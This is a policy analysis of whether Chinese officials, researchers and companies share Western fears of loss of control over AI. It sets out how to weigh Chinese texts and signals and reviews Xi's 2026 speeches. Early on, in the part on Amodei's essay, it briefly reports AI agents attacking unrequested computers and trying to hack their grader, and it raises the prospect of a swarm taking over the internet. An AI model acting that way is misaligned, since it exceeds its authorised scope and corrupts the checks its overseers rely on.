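# Whether Chinese AI developers and policymakers share Western concern about advanced AI, and how to judge the evidence

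## What is being asked, and about whom

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence, and scientists in both countries have warned that future systems could kill people in large numbers or escape human control. Western concern has been expressed publicly through open letters, resignations and government institutes. Outsiders rarely get to question the people who build and govern AI in China, so they have to infer whether those people share the concern from what they publish, fund, forbid and build. Observers have reached different conclusions. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, reported "mounting evidence" that China shares the concern about extreme risks. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), by the Singaporean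 broadcaster CNA, found that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. Some of this disagreement reflects real uncertainty about China, but a good deal of it arises because observers have different worries, or different people, in mind.

### The worry

In September 2026, the head of the American company Anthropic summarized Western concern about advanced AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The essay lists loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Only the first two matter here. Loss of control (in Chinese, *shikong*) means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass deaths or worse, from either misuse or loss of control.

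Both dangers come mainly from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and from what may follow them: AGI (artificial general intelligence), which would match people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would far surpass them. Amodei worries most about the route of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and each advance speeds up the next. Amodei dates a sharp acceleration of this kind to the summer of 2026. The essay also cites as evidence an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

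### A divided West

Amodei proposed slowing the pace at which companies improve their models. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would coordinate, and their governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general direction, though Altman stressed that "pacing" does not mean stopping. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta answered that each company already has the incentive, and the legal liability, to make its own models safe. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wanted no new laws. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Huang has said AI companies should "run as fast as they can".

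Politicians were divided too. President Trump blamed the warnings on "negative forces" (also reported in Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). His reason for pressing on was that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" without giving up America's edge over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, wanted action to slow development. Scientists have been arguing for longer. Sheehan noted in 2024 that they disagreed about whether powerful AI could threaten humanity at all, while some policy experts thought the subject a distraction from harms that AI already causes.

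"Western concern", then, is the view of one side in a Western argument, and it is a poor standard for judging a whole country. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The New York Times, 2026) shows how easily the comparison goes wrong. It opens by contrasting computer scientists in Silicon Valley, who lie awake over an AI that no one can stop, with the authorities in Beijing, who would shut it down and round up those responsible. This compares American scientists with the Chinese state. The contrast would have been smaller between the White House and the Chinese leadership. Chinese policy advisers like to quote the Party's saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, and Johnson's remark about losing the edge to China makes nearly the same point.

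Optimists also mistake one group's views for China's. In *Import AI 422*, his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". He based this on a study of about twenty models, conducted by researchers at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. In China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), Alex Colville objected that China's internet regulator puts political control first, citing the standard that companies must meet before they launch a model. Clark's evidence about scientists and Colville's evidence about a regulator are compatible.

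Comparing people with the same job title does not quite solve the problem either. Sheehan points out that company executives dominate the American debate, whereas in China senior academics sit on the advisory bodies and business leaders are less willing and less free to argue in public. A Chinese chief executive's silence about catastrophe is therefore weaker evidence of what they think than an American chief executive's silence.

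### Four levels of concern

Even about a single person or institution, "concerned" can mean several things, which cost very different amounts.

- Acknowledging: they state that the risk exists.
- Ranking high: they place it above other problems that compete for attention.
- Paying: they spend money, staff or political capital to reduce it.
- Slowing down: they accept slower development because of it.

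A November 2025 report from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, shows why the distinction between acknowledging a risk and ranking it matters. According to a summary in AI Safety in China, a newsletter of the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, CAICT sorted AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology behind them. It judged loss of control over AGI to be very severe but unlikely in the near term, and gave it "medium-low priority", a step below data leaks from chatbots in certain industries. It also asked for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. One observer could correctly report that a leading Chinese state think tank takes loss of control seriously, and another that the same think tank does not consider it a priority. They could argue without noticing that the first means CAICT acknowledges the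 risk, while the second is describing how CAICT ranks it.

Reaching one level does not require having reached the ones before it. A ministry may fund research on a danger it ranks low, because the research is cheap. A company may develop slowly because it cannot buy enough chips, in which case we can infer nothing about its fears from its pace.

The same test should apply to Westerners. In a follow-up essay, Amodei promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research on improving future models. Häggström (2026), who wants development to stop altogether, treats the offer as close to worthless in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Two weeks is about as much slowing as the most prominent Western advocate of slowing had volunteered by December 2026. Anyone who finds that Chinese companies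 have not slowed down should compare them with that offer.

### Who is who in China

Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, mapped the Chinese bureaucracy after President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in May 2026, with the warning that outsiders can see little of its turf wars and that parts of the map are informed speculation. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) covers much the same ground. The main actors, and the hold each has over the others, are these:

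| Actor | Main interest or task | Power over others |
|---|---|---|
| Party leadership | Political control; catching up with the United States | Sets direction and approves major policy |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Control of online content, and lately other AI risks | Issues binding rules; can keep a service off the market |
| National Development and Reform Commission (planning) | Growth, computing infrastructure, the spread of AI through the economy | Coordinates ministries; co-signs rules; influences funding |
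| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial uses of AI | Co-signs the CAC's rules; oversees industry standards |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Long-range research strategy | Funds projects and advises the leadership; little direct part in regulation |
| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence, state security, cyber vulnerabilities | Enforces within its own field |
| TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | Technical standards for AI | Writes standards that the CAC can enforce |
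| CAICT | Research and model testing for the industry ministry | Advises |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Building AI; research on its safety | Advises |
| Companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu | Launching and selling models | None over regulators, though some help to draft standards |
| Concordia AI | Connecting Chinese and foreign safety specialists | None |

Real power lies with the Party, which works through commissions above the ministries and committees inside them. The CAC is the office of one such commission, chaired by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. Colville places the CAC directly under the Party's Propaganda Department, which does not match Sheehan's account. The confusion probably arises because the CAC's director is also a deputy head of that department, as Asia Society notes. On either account, the agency developed as a content regulator, and this shapes its approach to AI.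 *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an autumn 2024 survey of Chinese bodies that resemble the British and American AI safety institutes, concluded that the CAC would probably be the one to block a model's launch on safety grounds.

The planning commission's role is less clear. According to Sheehan, the leadership asked it to coordinate AI policy after ChatGPT showed how far China had fallen behind, but never announced this, and nobody outside knows how well the arrangement works. The Ministry of State Security can influence opinion without issuing a rule. In March 2026 it published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" about the risks of OpenClaw, an AI agent, and AI Safety in China reports that the phrase passed a million views on one social network.

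Outsiders most need to know which of these bodies have expertise and which have authority. Asia Society finds that the Chinese bodies best able to test frontier models have little power to act on the results, while the powerful ones lack the specialists. Washington has much the same problem. The Chinese documents that sound most like Western warnings tend to come from the experts. Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, wrote a framework for managing frontier risks with Concordia AI. Scientists like these also pressed for CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces its origins to the worries of a small group in the late 2010s. The experts' writings are good evidence of what they think and what officials have had the chance to hear. To learn what officials have decided, one has to look at the CAC, the planning commission and the Party's own texts.

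Concordia AI carefully translates and summarises much of what foreigners read about AI safety in China. But because its subject is safety, a reader who relies on it will see the Chinese documents that discuss safety and few of the many that do not. The range of sources is also narrow. For English-language leads, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* relied on Concordia's publications, Sheehan's articles and a single book chapter.

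### The word *anquan*

English separates safety, which concerns accidents and faults, from security, which usually implies an enemy. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned of a narrower focus. That change of name is hard to convey in Chinese.

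Translators working from Chinese into English have to decide whether to write "safety", "security" or both, and they decide differently. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* translates the title of CAICT's November 2025 report as "AI Safety/Security Research Report", whereas Concordia AI calls it a report on AI safety. The official English version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* uses "safety" in its title, but its first principle includes a commitment to "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security", which is the vocabulary of Chinese foreign policy.

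Translating *anquan* as either "safety" or "security" can mislead. "Safety" can make a censorship rule look like a precaution against rogue machines. The standard that Colville cited lists 31 *anquan* risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. "Security" can hide a concern about rogue machines. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) presents a Chinese think tank's paper as an "AI Security White Paper", which suggests hackers and spies, but the paper's discussion of *anquan* goes back to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and mentions Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

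For years senior officials have promised to keep AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", a phrase with the same ambiguity in both "safe/secure" and "controllable". A Western reader takes "controllable" to mean the opposite of loss of control, but Sheehan judged from the context that the phrase had mostly meant national security and China's sovereign control over the technology. Sheehan writes "safety/security" wherever the meaning is unclear, which is clumsy but honest. The harms listed near the word are usually the best guide to its meaning. An author who lists separatism and rumours means political security, while one who lists deception by models or self-replication means something close to what Amodei means.

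*Tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI, also needs careful reading. It literally means "general-purpose AI", which could describe any current chatbot. A Chinese plan to develop it may therefore mean a race to match the human mind, or only a wish for more versatile software.

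## How to weigh a piece of evidence

Specialists can draw different conclusions from the same Chinese text. DigiChina's *Forum* gathered specialists' reactions to Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies pointed out that Xi had spoken specifically of "loss of control" over AI, for the first known time. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group pointed out that Chinese models were approaching the frontier, which gave China's leaders more reason to show foreigners that they had the same concerns. Lu left open whether the change was "strategic or opportunistic". It helps more to list the possible explanations and ask how likely the speech would be under each than to reread the speech, which will not settle the question.

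### Four rival readings

Most accounts of what Chinese leaders think about AI risk rest on one of four readings, or on a mixture of them.

The shared-worry reading is that Chinese developers and policymakers fear roughly what Amodei fears but prefer remedies other than slowing down, such as regulation and technical standards. Sheehan leans towards this reading but adds that the concern is still linked to geopolitical competition. Scott Singer, also of Carnegie, leans towards it for companies. The major Chinese developers signed a pledge on AI safety in December 2024, in which Singer saw "a surprising consensus" with American developers, as China Media Project reports. An opinion piece in *TIME*, summarised by Longterm Wiki, makes a similar case about the government, citing its rules for generative AI and recommendation algorithms.

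On the control-first reading, China's leaders mainly fear that AI will weaken the Party's hold on information and society. Colville holds this view, and Lee (2026) argues for it most fully in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* Lee, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project in the United States, argues that Americans are weighing speed against safety, while the Chinese are weighing it against control. Lee's main evidence is a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen listed six kinds of AI risk, beginning with political security, where one danger was that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could set off unrest. Chen proposed stronger Party leadership, better monitoring and home-grown technology, but did not call for a slowdown. Lee accepts that some people in China work on loss of control, but thinks they have far less authority than the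 security and industrial ministries. Lee also questions who Xi thinks should have control when he says that AI must stay under human control.

The diplomatic reading is that Chinese officials talk about safety to win influence abroad. Lu's remark about incentives supports this reading, as does China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall*, which finds that the 2017 national AI plan put international status ahead of security and economic growth among AI's benefits. CnAISDA also fits this reading, since AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) describes it as a platform for engaging foreigners, with no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese.

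On the growth-first reading, Chinese leaders consider the risk of catastrophe real but remote, and put the economy ahead of it. AI Frontiers takes this view, judging frontier safety a secondary priority in China both at home and abroad. In an interview for Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), Sheehan offers a reason: Americans fit every new result into a story about approaching AGI, but China's political leaders have not been drawn to that conclusion. This is compatible with Sheehan's 2024 evidence for the other side, which was that concern was growing, because the 2026 remark is about how far that concern has got.

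All four readings could be true at once, of different people. A researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory may fear loss of control while Chen worries about fake videos and the planning commission worries about growth. A single leader may even think a catastrophe is possible, far off, and worth mentioning at a summit. But the readings lead to different expectations. Only the shared-worry reading predicts that a regulator would hold back a politically harmless model because it had resisted shutdown in a test. Safety work that nobody advertises abroad counts against the diplomatic reading. A forced slowdown of Chinese companies would be hard to reconcile with the growth-first reading.

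### How far to change one's mind

A piece of evidence supports an explanation only to the extent that it is more likely under that explanation than under the alternatives. ChinaFile's *Why Do We Keep Writing About Chinese Politics*, an essay from before the 2017 Party congress, describes three men standing behind plain boxes. Two of them pick up their boxes, but the man in the middle takes hold of his and does not lift it. He may be weak, his box may be heavy or contain a bomb, or he may never have meant to lift it. Similarly, a Chinese AI company that publishes little research on controlling its models may be indifferent to the danger, or it may expect to rely on work done elsewhere. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese labs think they can piggyback on American work on the problem.

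Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain agency ranks loss of control high. The agency then publishes a voluntary document with a line about loss of control. Such lines are common, so the observer guesses that an agency that ranks the risk high would include one 80% of the time, and an agency that doesn't would include one 50% of the time. Out of 100 such agencies, 24 of the 30 that rank the risk high would include the line, as would 35 of the 70 that don't. Of the 59 agencies with the line, 24 rank the risk high, so the observer should raise the estimate from 30% to 41%.

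Suppose instead that the agency issues a binding rule against loss of control that burdens its own country's firms. A worried agency might do this 30% of the time, and an unworried one perhaps 3% of the time. Nine of the 30 worried agencies would then issue the rule, along with about two of the other 70, so the estimated chance that the agency is worried rises to 81%.

The work is done by the ratio of the two likelihoods, which is 1.6 for the line (80 to 50) and 10 for the rule (30 to 3). In general:

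new odds = old odds × (likelihood if the reading is true ÷ likelihood if it is false)

A 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying by 10 gives 30 to 7, which is 81%. The same method covers what the agency does not do:

| Invented observation | Likelihood if the agency ranks the risk high | Likelihood if it does not | Estimate, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line in a voluntary document | 80% | 50% | 41% |
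| No such line | 20% | 50% | 15% |
| Binding rule that costs its own firms | 30% | 3% | 81% |
| No such rule | 70% | 97% | 24% |
| Binding rule that also serves censorship | 30% | 20% | 39% |

The lack of a binding rule only slightly lowers the probability that an agency is worried, because most worried agencies would not have issued one either. Leaving out an easy and fashionable line about AI risk lowers it more. The result also depends on the starting estimate. A sceptic who began at 10% would reach only 53% after seeing a binding rule, so two people can agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about whether the agency is worried.

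### Costly signals

The binding rule in the example is a costly signal, a statement or act that would be a burden to someone who did not hold the attitude it suggests. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders send such signals to other states. They can tie their hands by making a public commitment that their own people will punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by spending resources at the start, for example by mobilising troops.

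*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the idea to AI. It added two mechanisms from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* to Fearon's two. Installment costs are incurred later, as when a government agrees to continuing verification of its AI systems or to ongoing accounting of the chips in its data centres. Reducible costs are incurred at the start but can be recovered, as with investment in models whose workings people can understand. In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms could make a signal more credible when the cost was high, and reducible costs could do so even when it was low.

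Hand-tying works less well in China, because it needs an audience that can punish a broken promise. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) attributes the quiet of that debate to "control, not consent". A public that cannot object can hardly hold the government to a pledge, though foreign governments can to some extent. Chinese companies have also faced little penalty for ignoring their pledges. AI Frontiers reported that none of those that signed the international safety commitments made in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them yet, though compliance was patchy elsewhere too.

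Sunk costs have a different weakness. CSET counts licensing and registration requirements for AI algorithms among them, and China's filing system, part of its generative AI rules, takes companies time and money. But a government that cared only about political content would impose such a system as well. The last line of the table assumes that an unworried agency has its own reason to issue the rule and would do so 20% of the time. The estimate then ends at 39%, lower than after the line in the voluntary document. A sunk cost is good evidence of concern only if nobody would accept it for some other reason.

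People also differ in how readily they believe a signal. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) tested both of Fearon's mechanisms on members of the Israeli parliament. Both worked, but how much a legislator believed them depended on the legislator's general outlook on foreign policy, not on political or military experience. This is a good reason to write down one's likelihoods before looking at the evidence, when it is harder to bias them.

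Statements that require no sacrifice from the speaker are still some evidence. Trager (2010) argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that such diplomatic statements can be informative, because governments know that other states will act on what they hear. A Chinese minister who raises loss of control in public invites requests for talks and incident reports, which a minister who thought the subject foolish might prefer to avoid. Such a statement is therefore reason to raise the probability that the concern is sincere by a few percentage points.

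### Questions to ask of a text

Most evidence on China consists of texts, and the likelihoods depend on who wrote them and under what conditions. An outsider should start with the rank of the author and the outlet. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) sets out a ranking based on the work of Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst, and Michael Swaine, then at Carnegie. The ranking gives a comment as much authority as the institution that issues it.

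| Authority | Typical texts | What they are good evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | Speeches by top leaders, statements by ministry spokespeople, editorials in the *People's Daily* | The position of the leadership or the ministry |
| Quasi-authoritative | *People's Daily* commentaries under pen names such as "Zhong Sheng" | Views that the paper's editors want to promote |
| Non-authoritative | Signed articles by scholars, most of the *Global Times* | The writer's view, and the limits of permitted debate |

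It is not always clear which category a source belongs in. Swaine later moved the Zhong Sheng articles down to the top of the non-authoritative group. Chen's essay is also hard to place, because Chen is a very senior official who signed it but published it in a cybersecurity magazine. It is strong evidence of what the minister of state security wants people to worry about, and weaker evidence of how the whole leadership ranks AI risks. Signed articles in *Qiushi*, the Party's top theory journal, require the same care.

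Foreign journalists often quote the *Global Times* because it publishes quickly and is easy to quote. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, published there in September, Qi (2026) wrote that Chinese experts regarded both sides of the American debate as attempts to contain China. The article shows what the authorities allow a popular newspaper to print, but it is not Beijing's official reply to Amodei. Such pieces can also reveal domestic pressure on the government, the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss told The China Project. Official social media accounts need similar caution. *Tracking the DF Express* (Ji, 2025), a guide for people who study China's nuclear forces, warns that young staff run many of these accounts and sometimes go further than their instructions.

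Ignoring the rank of a source can lead to the wrong conclusion about Chinese views. *Chinese Assessments of AI*, by Arcesati and Creemers, discusses four translated texts, which range from the official summary of a State Council meeting to a journal article by a professor and a master's student. The summary presents AI as a way to modernise the economy, while the article is full of alarm about American hegemony, manipulated public opinion and mass unemployment. Someone who read only the article and ignored who wrote it might report that China is frightened of AI, when the article shows only the views of one professor and one student.

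The intended audience matters nearly as much. A safety document that exists only in English, or that officials present only at summits, is about as likely to appear if the motive is diplomatic as if the worry is shared. Texts for Chinese readers are better evidence. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues against the suspicion that Chinese warnings are a trick to fool foreigners, because most of the statements it collects come from Chinese platforms, many of them from speeches to Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them in English. It concedes that some experts may speak up mainly to join a global class of visionaries, most probably those who came to the subject late and have little of substance to say. The "internal" publications that circulate among officials would be the best evidence. Miller describes them in *Valedictory* as relatively open and uncensored, but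 outsiders have seen only scattered examples.

One should also check the original wording. Arcesati's point about Xi's speech, for example, depends on the word *shikong* ("loss of control"), which was new in that setting. Another use of the older, ambiguous *kekong* ("controllable") would have told us little. Even so, Arcesati did not think the new word showed that China's leaders worry about misaligned AI in the way that foreign safety researchers do. Machine translation is risky for this kind of work. In an example from Ji, software mistranslated a military newspaper headline about how real the growth in NATO's spending was, turning the classical expression for "how much" into "geometry".

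A Chinese text may also repeat a leader's phrase. Once Xi has used one, ministries, provinces, newspapers and professors will use it too, whatever they think. If ten bodies publish the line from the invented example, an observer who treats them as ten independent observations will multiply the odds by 1.6 ten times and arrive at 98%. But if nine of them copied the first because they had to, the right answer is still 41%. Sometimes an order requires the copying. The China Project describes a reported instruction from January 2017 that news about relations with the United States must use only the state news agency's text. The first appearance of a phrase, a change in it, and anything a body adds of its own deserve attention.

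Foreign commentary can repeat itself. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion as Lee, that Beijing has a more immediate fear of people using AI to tear society apart. It also cites Chen's essay, as Lee does, so the two opinions are largely one piece of evidence. Chinese discussion can also repeat Western arguments. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* found urgent and credible Chinese summaries of essays by Amodei and others. The summaries show that these arguments have reached China, but they are weaker evidence of how many readers accept them.

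The weight of a statement also depends on what its author could safely have said instead. A blog post by the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu, translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), is a rare case in which an author openly acknowledges that limit. Liu wrote that AI might lead either to communism or to a world in which a few companies control most resources. After saying how communism would raise living standards, Liu broke off: "let's stop here; I'm worried this won't clear the censors otherwise". Yet Liu felt free to attack Anthropic and to admit to having joined a "cruel arms race" that would destroy Liu's own line of work. Attacking an American company was safe, so the attack is weak evidence of Liu's views. The admission did Liu no obvious good, which makes it more believable.

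How freely Chinese experts can speak varies by subject. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, they have considerable leeway on matters where the leadership has not yet settled its view, and much less once it has. The Chinese summaries of Western essays often left out competition with the United States and the Party's control of AI. A Chinese scientist who warns about runaway machines but never asks whether the Party can be trusted with them may have no opinion about the Party's role, or may have a strong one and not voice it.

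Silence is the hardest evidence to interpret. When Beijing removed two senior generals in January 2026, it gave no credible explanation, and China Leadership Monitor notes that many theories emerged instead. *Mitigating Missingness in Analysing Chinese Policy* found that nearly 20% of policy documents were no longer available two years after publication, and that a document's bearing on national security was one of the main factors in whether the government was open about it. The documents most relevant to catastrophic risk may therefore be the most likely to be missing. But a deletion does not prove that the text revealed a secret. Ji recalls that the Chinese army's account once took down a patriotic article because it quoted a poem by a notorious collaborator with Japan.

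Silence is weaker evidence when an organization keeps some of its work secret. In the invented example, the lack of a line about loss of control cut the estimate from 30% to 15%. If outsiders could see only half of what such agencies write, the estimate would fall only to 26%. DeepSeek is a real example. Lee cites a report that the company tests its models for frontier risks and does not publish the results, so its silence on the subject is poor evidence that it does no testing.

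## What leaders and official outlets say

Between October 2023 and August 2026, China's leaders repeatedly said that people must keep control of AI, and in 2026 Xi began to speak of losing it. They did not propose slowing AI development in any of their main statements. These statements are reliable evidence of the leadership's declared position, but they don't show how worried the leaders are.

| Date | Speaker and setting | Main audience | Most relevant claim | Highest level of concern |
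|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Xi, Belt and Road Forum (Global AI Governance Initiative) | Foreign | Developers should keep AI under human control | Acknowledging |
| July 2024 | Party Central Committee, Third Plenum decision | Domestic | China should set up oversight systems for AI *anquan* | Ranking high, though for *anquan* in general |
| January 2025 | Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, World Economic Forum, Davos | Foreign | Unrestrained competition in AI is dangerous | Acknowledging |
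| April 2025 | Xi, Politburo study session | Domestic | China must close its gaps in AI and prepare for emergencies | Acknowledging |
| July 2025 | Premier Li Qiang, World AI Conference, Shanghai | Both | Humanity should always control AI | Acknowledging |
| January 2026 | Xi, Politburo study session | Domestic | Officials should prepare for technology getting out of control | Acknowledging |
| 8 July 2026 | Xi, national science meeting, Beijing | Domestic | AI is more and more plainly a double-edged sword | Acknowledging |
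| 17 July 2026 | Xi, World AI Conference, Shanghai | Both | Measures against loss of control must keep up with AI | Acknowledging, with a call to pay |

### From "human control" to "loss of control"

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative to an audience of foreign governments, and the Chinese state kept promoting it abroad. Five days after the announcement, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang (2023), asked the Secretary-General in *Global AI Governance Initiative* to circulate it as a General Assembly document. The text, in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), has eleven proposals. The second calls for respect for national sovereignty, and the fourth opposes "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI. The fifth demands that developers "ensure that AI always remains under human control", listed between requirements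 for accurate data and traceable systems. The text includes a warning about terrorists misusing AI but does not describe what would happen if human control failed.

The Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee in July 2024, addressed officials at home. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* describes it as the country's most important political meeting that year. The plenum's decision made "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI" a national priority and listed it beside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. The official study materials, which Xi co-edited, stress preventing risks before they appear, according to *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Of the statements in the table, the decision comes closest to ranking AI risk high. But the word translated as "safety" is *anquan*, which also means "security",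 so an official who worried only about online rumours could carry out the instruction in good faith. The listing beside biological security and natural disasters suggests that the drafters also had large physical harms in mind.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that Ding, one of China's seven most senior officials, warned at Davos of unrestrained global competition in AI. This is the early statement that sounds most like Amodei, who also fears a race. It is still weak evidence of shared concern, because the country that is behind gains most when everyone holds back, and a general warning doesn't commit China to anything.

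Three months later Xi chaired a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials. CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026) explains that an outside expert briefs the leadership at these sessions, and that the choice of subject can show what the leadership considers important. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* translates the official summary, in which Xi mostly talked about catching up. He called AI a strategic technology, admitted that China was weak in basic theory and core technologies, and told officials to redouble their efforts. He also asked for emergency planning for AI. That June, the Carnegie Endowment took a recent speech by Xi as a sign that the experts behind CnAISDA might be influencing the leadership.

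The expert who briefed the Politburo was Zheng Nanning, a former university president. In July 2025, Zheng spoke publicly about frontier risks for the first time, telling the World AI Conference that AI was beginning to improve itself and that, once it ran its own training, it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) notes that safety took up one slide of the talk. It is not publicly known whether Zheng showed the Politburo a similar slide, but the leadership had at least chosen to be briefed by someone who takes recursive self-improvement seriously.

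At the same conference, Li Qiang said that humanity should always control AI, in a speech much like the one he gave there the year before. The conference also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals, including safety tests that countries would mutually recognise, a global framework for sharing information about threats, and more spending on research into how models work. Carrying these out would be a clear case of spending money and effort to reduce risk. But the conference issued the plan in its own name, not the central government's, and Concordia AI could not find a public body responsible for implementing it.

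Concordia AI staff who heard Li's speech in person report that Li discussed some of these subjects in more depth than the published summary does. Similarly, the official account of a meeting between the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Chen Jining, a Politburo member who runs Shanghai, refers to Chen "coordinating development with safety" without indicating which dangers they discussed. Hinton's public speeches that week were largely about loss of control. A speaker may well have mentioned loss of control, therefore, even if the official summary leaves it out.

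In a January 2026 speech to the Politburo about the industries of the future, *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* ("Planning ahead for future industries"), Xi (2026) told officials to prepare for new kinds of risk, such as technology getting out of control (*shikong*), ethical lapses and the abuse of data. The instruction is only a few words long, covers every emerging technology, and comes in the last of five policy points, after money, government purchasing and talent. Even so, the general secretary gave it to the country's most powerful officials, in a meeting with no foreign guests.

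### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

In July 2026 Xi spoke about AI twice. He first addressed the country's scientists, at a joint meeting of the national academies and the science awards, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026). That speech was mostly cheerful, but Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes a change of tone on AI, from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

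Nine days later Xi opened the World AI Conference, attending in person for the first time. He began his speech by asking how people should live with machines that have started to think, how they can stay secure when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, and how everyone can benefit when the gap between rich and poor countries keeps widening. The full text was published in Chinese and English as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026).

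Four proposals follow:

- Openness and innovation, including open-source AI and its use in every industry.
- Awareness of risk, so that AI stays "secure and controllable".
- Respect for the world's different civilisations, whose cultures AI should not erode.
- Better global governance, with the United Nations in an important role and help for developing countries.

Xi discusses danger mainly in the proposal on risk, where he calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI is always under human control". He ends the same paragraph by complaining about countries that stretch the idea of national security and put their own security above that of others, which is how Beijing usually describes American export controls.

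The paragraph also mentions "inherent and secondary" risks, a phrase that specialists noticed. The Chinese for "inherent", *neisheng*, means arising from within. Arcesati thought the word might be a sign that Xi worries about flaws in the design of models. Kristy Loke, one of four contributors to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), thought the distinction overlapped with the Western one between misaligned systems and misused ones. Both readings are reasonable, but the phrase could also cover software bugs and leaked data.

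*Shikong* appears once, near the end. In the official English, AI is advancing "at a staggering speed" and people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese wording is stronger because it ties the need for precautions to the technology's pace: the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve those measures.

Elsewhere the English version puts more stress on safety. It says China lays "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", while the Chinese says China gives equal weight to development and *anquan*. Someone who read only the English would think Xi gave safety a higher priority than he did. In both languages Xi compares AI to a fine horse that should run fast and steadily, which is hard to read as a wish to slow AI development.

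The speech is some evidence that AI risk has moved up the leadership's list of priorities. Lu, writing in the same forum as Arcesati, observed that leaders had usually mentioned safety at the end of their remarks or in a catch-all sentence. In this speech, the second of four proposals was devoted to safety, and the closing paragraph mentioned it again. Development still came first, however, and took up more of the speech.

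Xi's comments on safety struck foreigners who work on AI safety. One leading researcher joked to Paul Triolo that they "could have been written by me", and Triolo called them groundbreaking. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, put the *shikong* sentence first in a list of encouraging quotations. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) presents the quotations as showing a desire "to coordinate on the problem of AI". Xi asked for coordination on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, but he did not mention limits on how capable a model may become.

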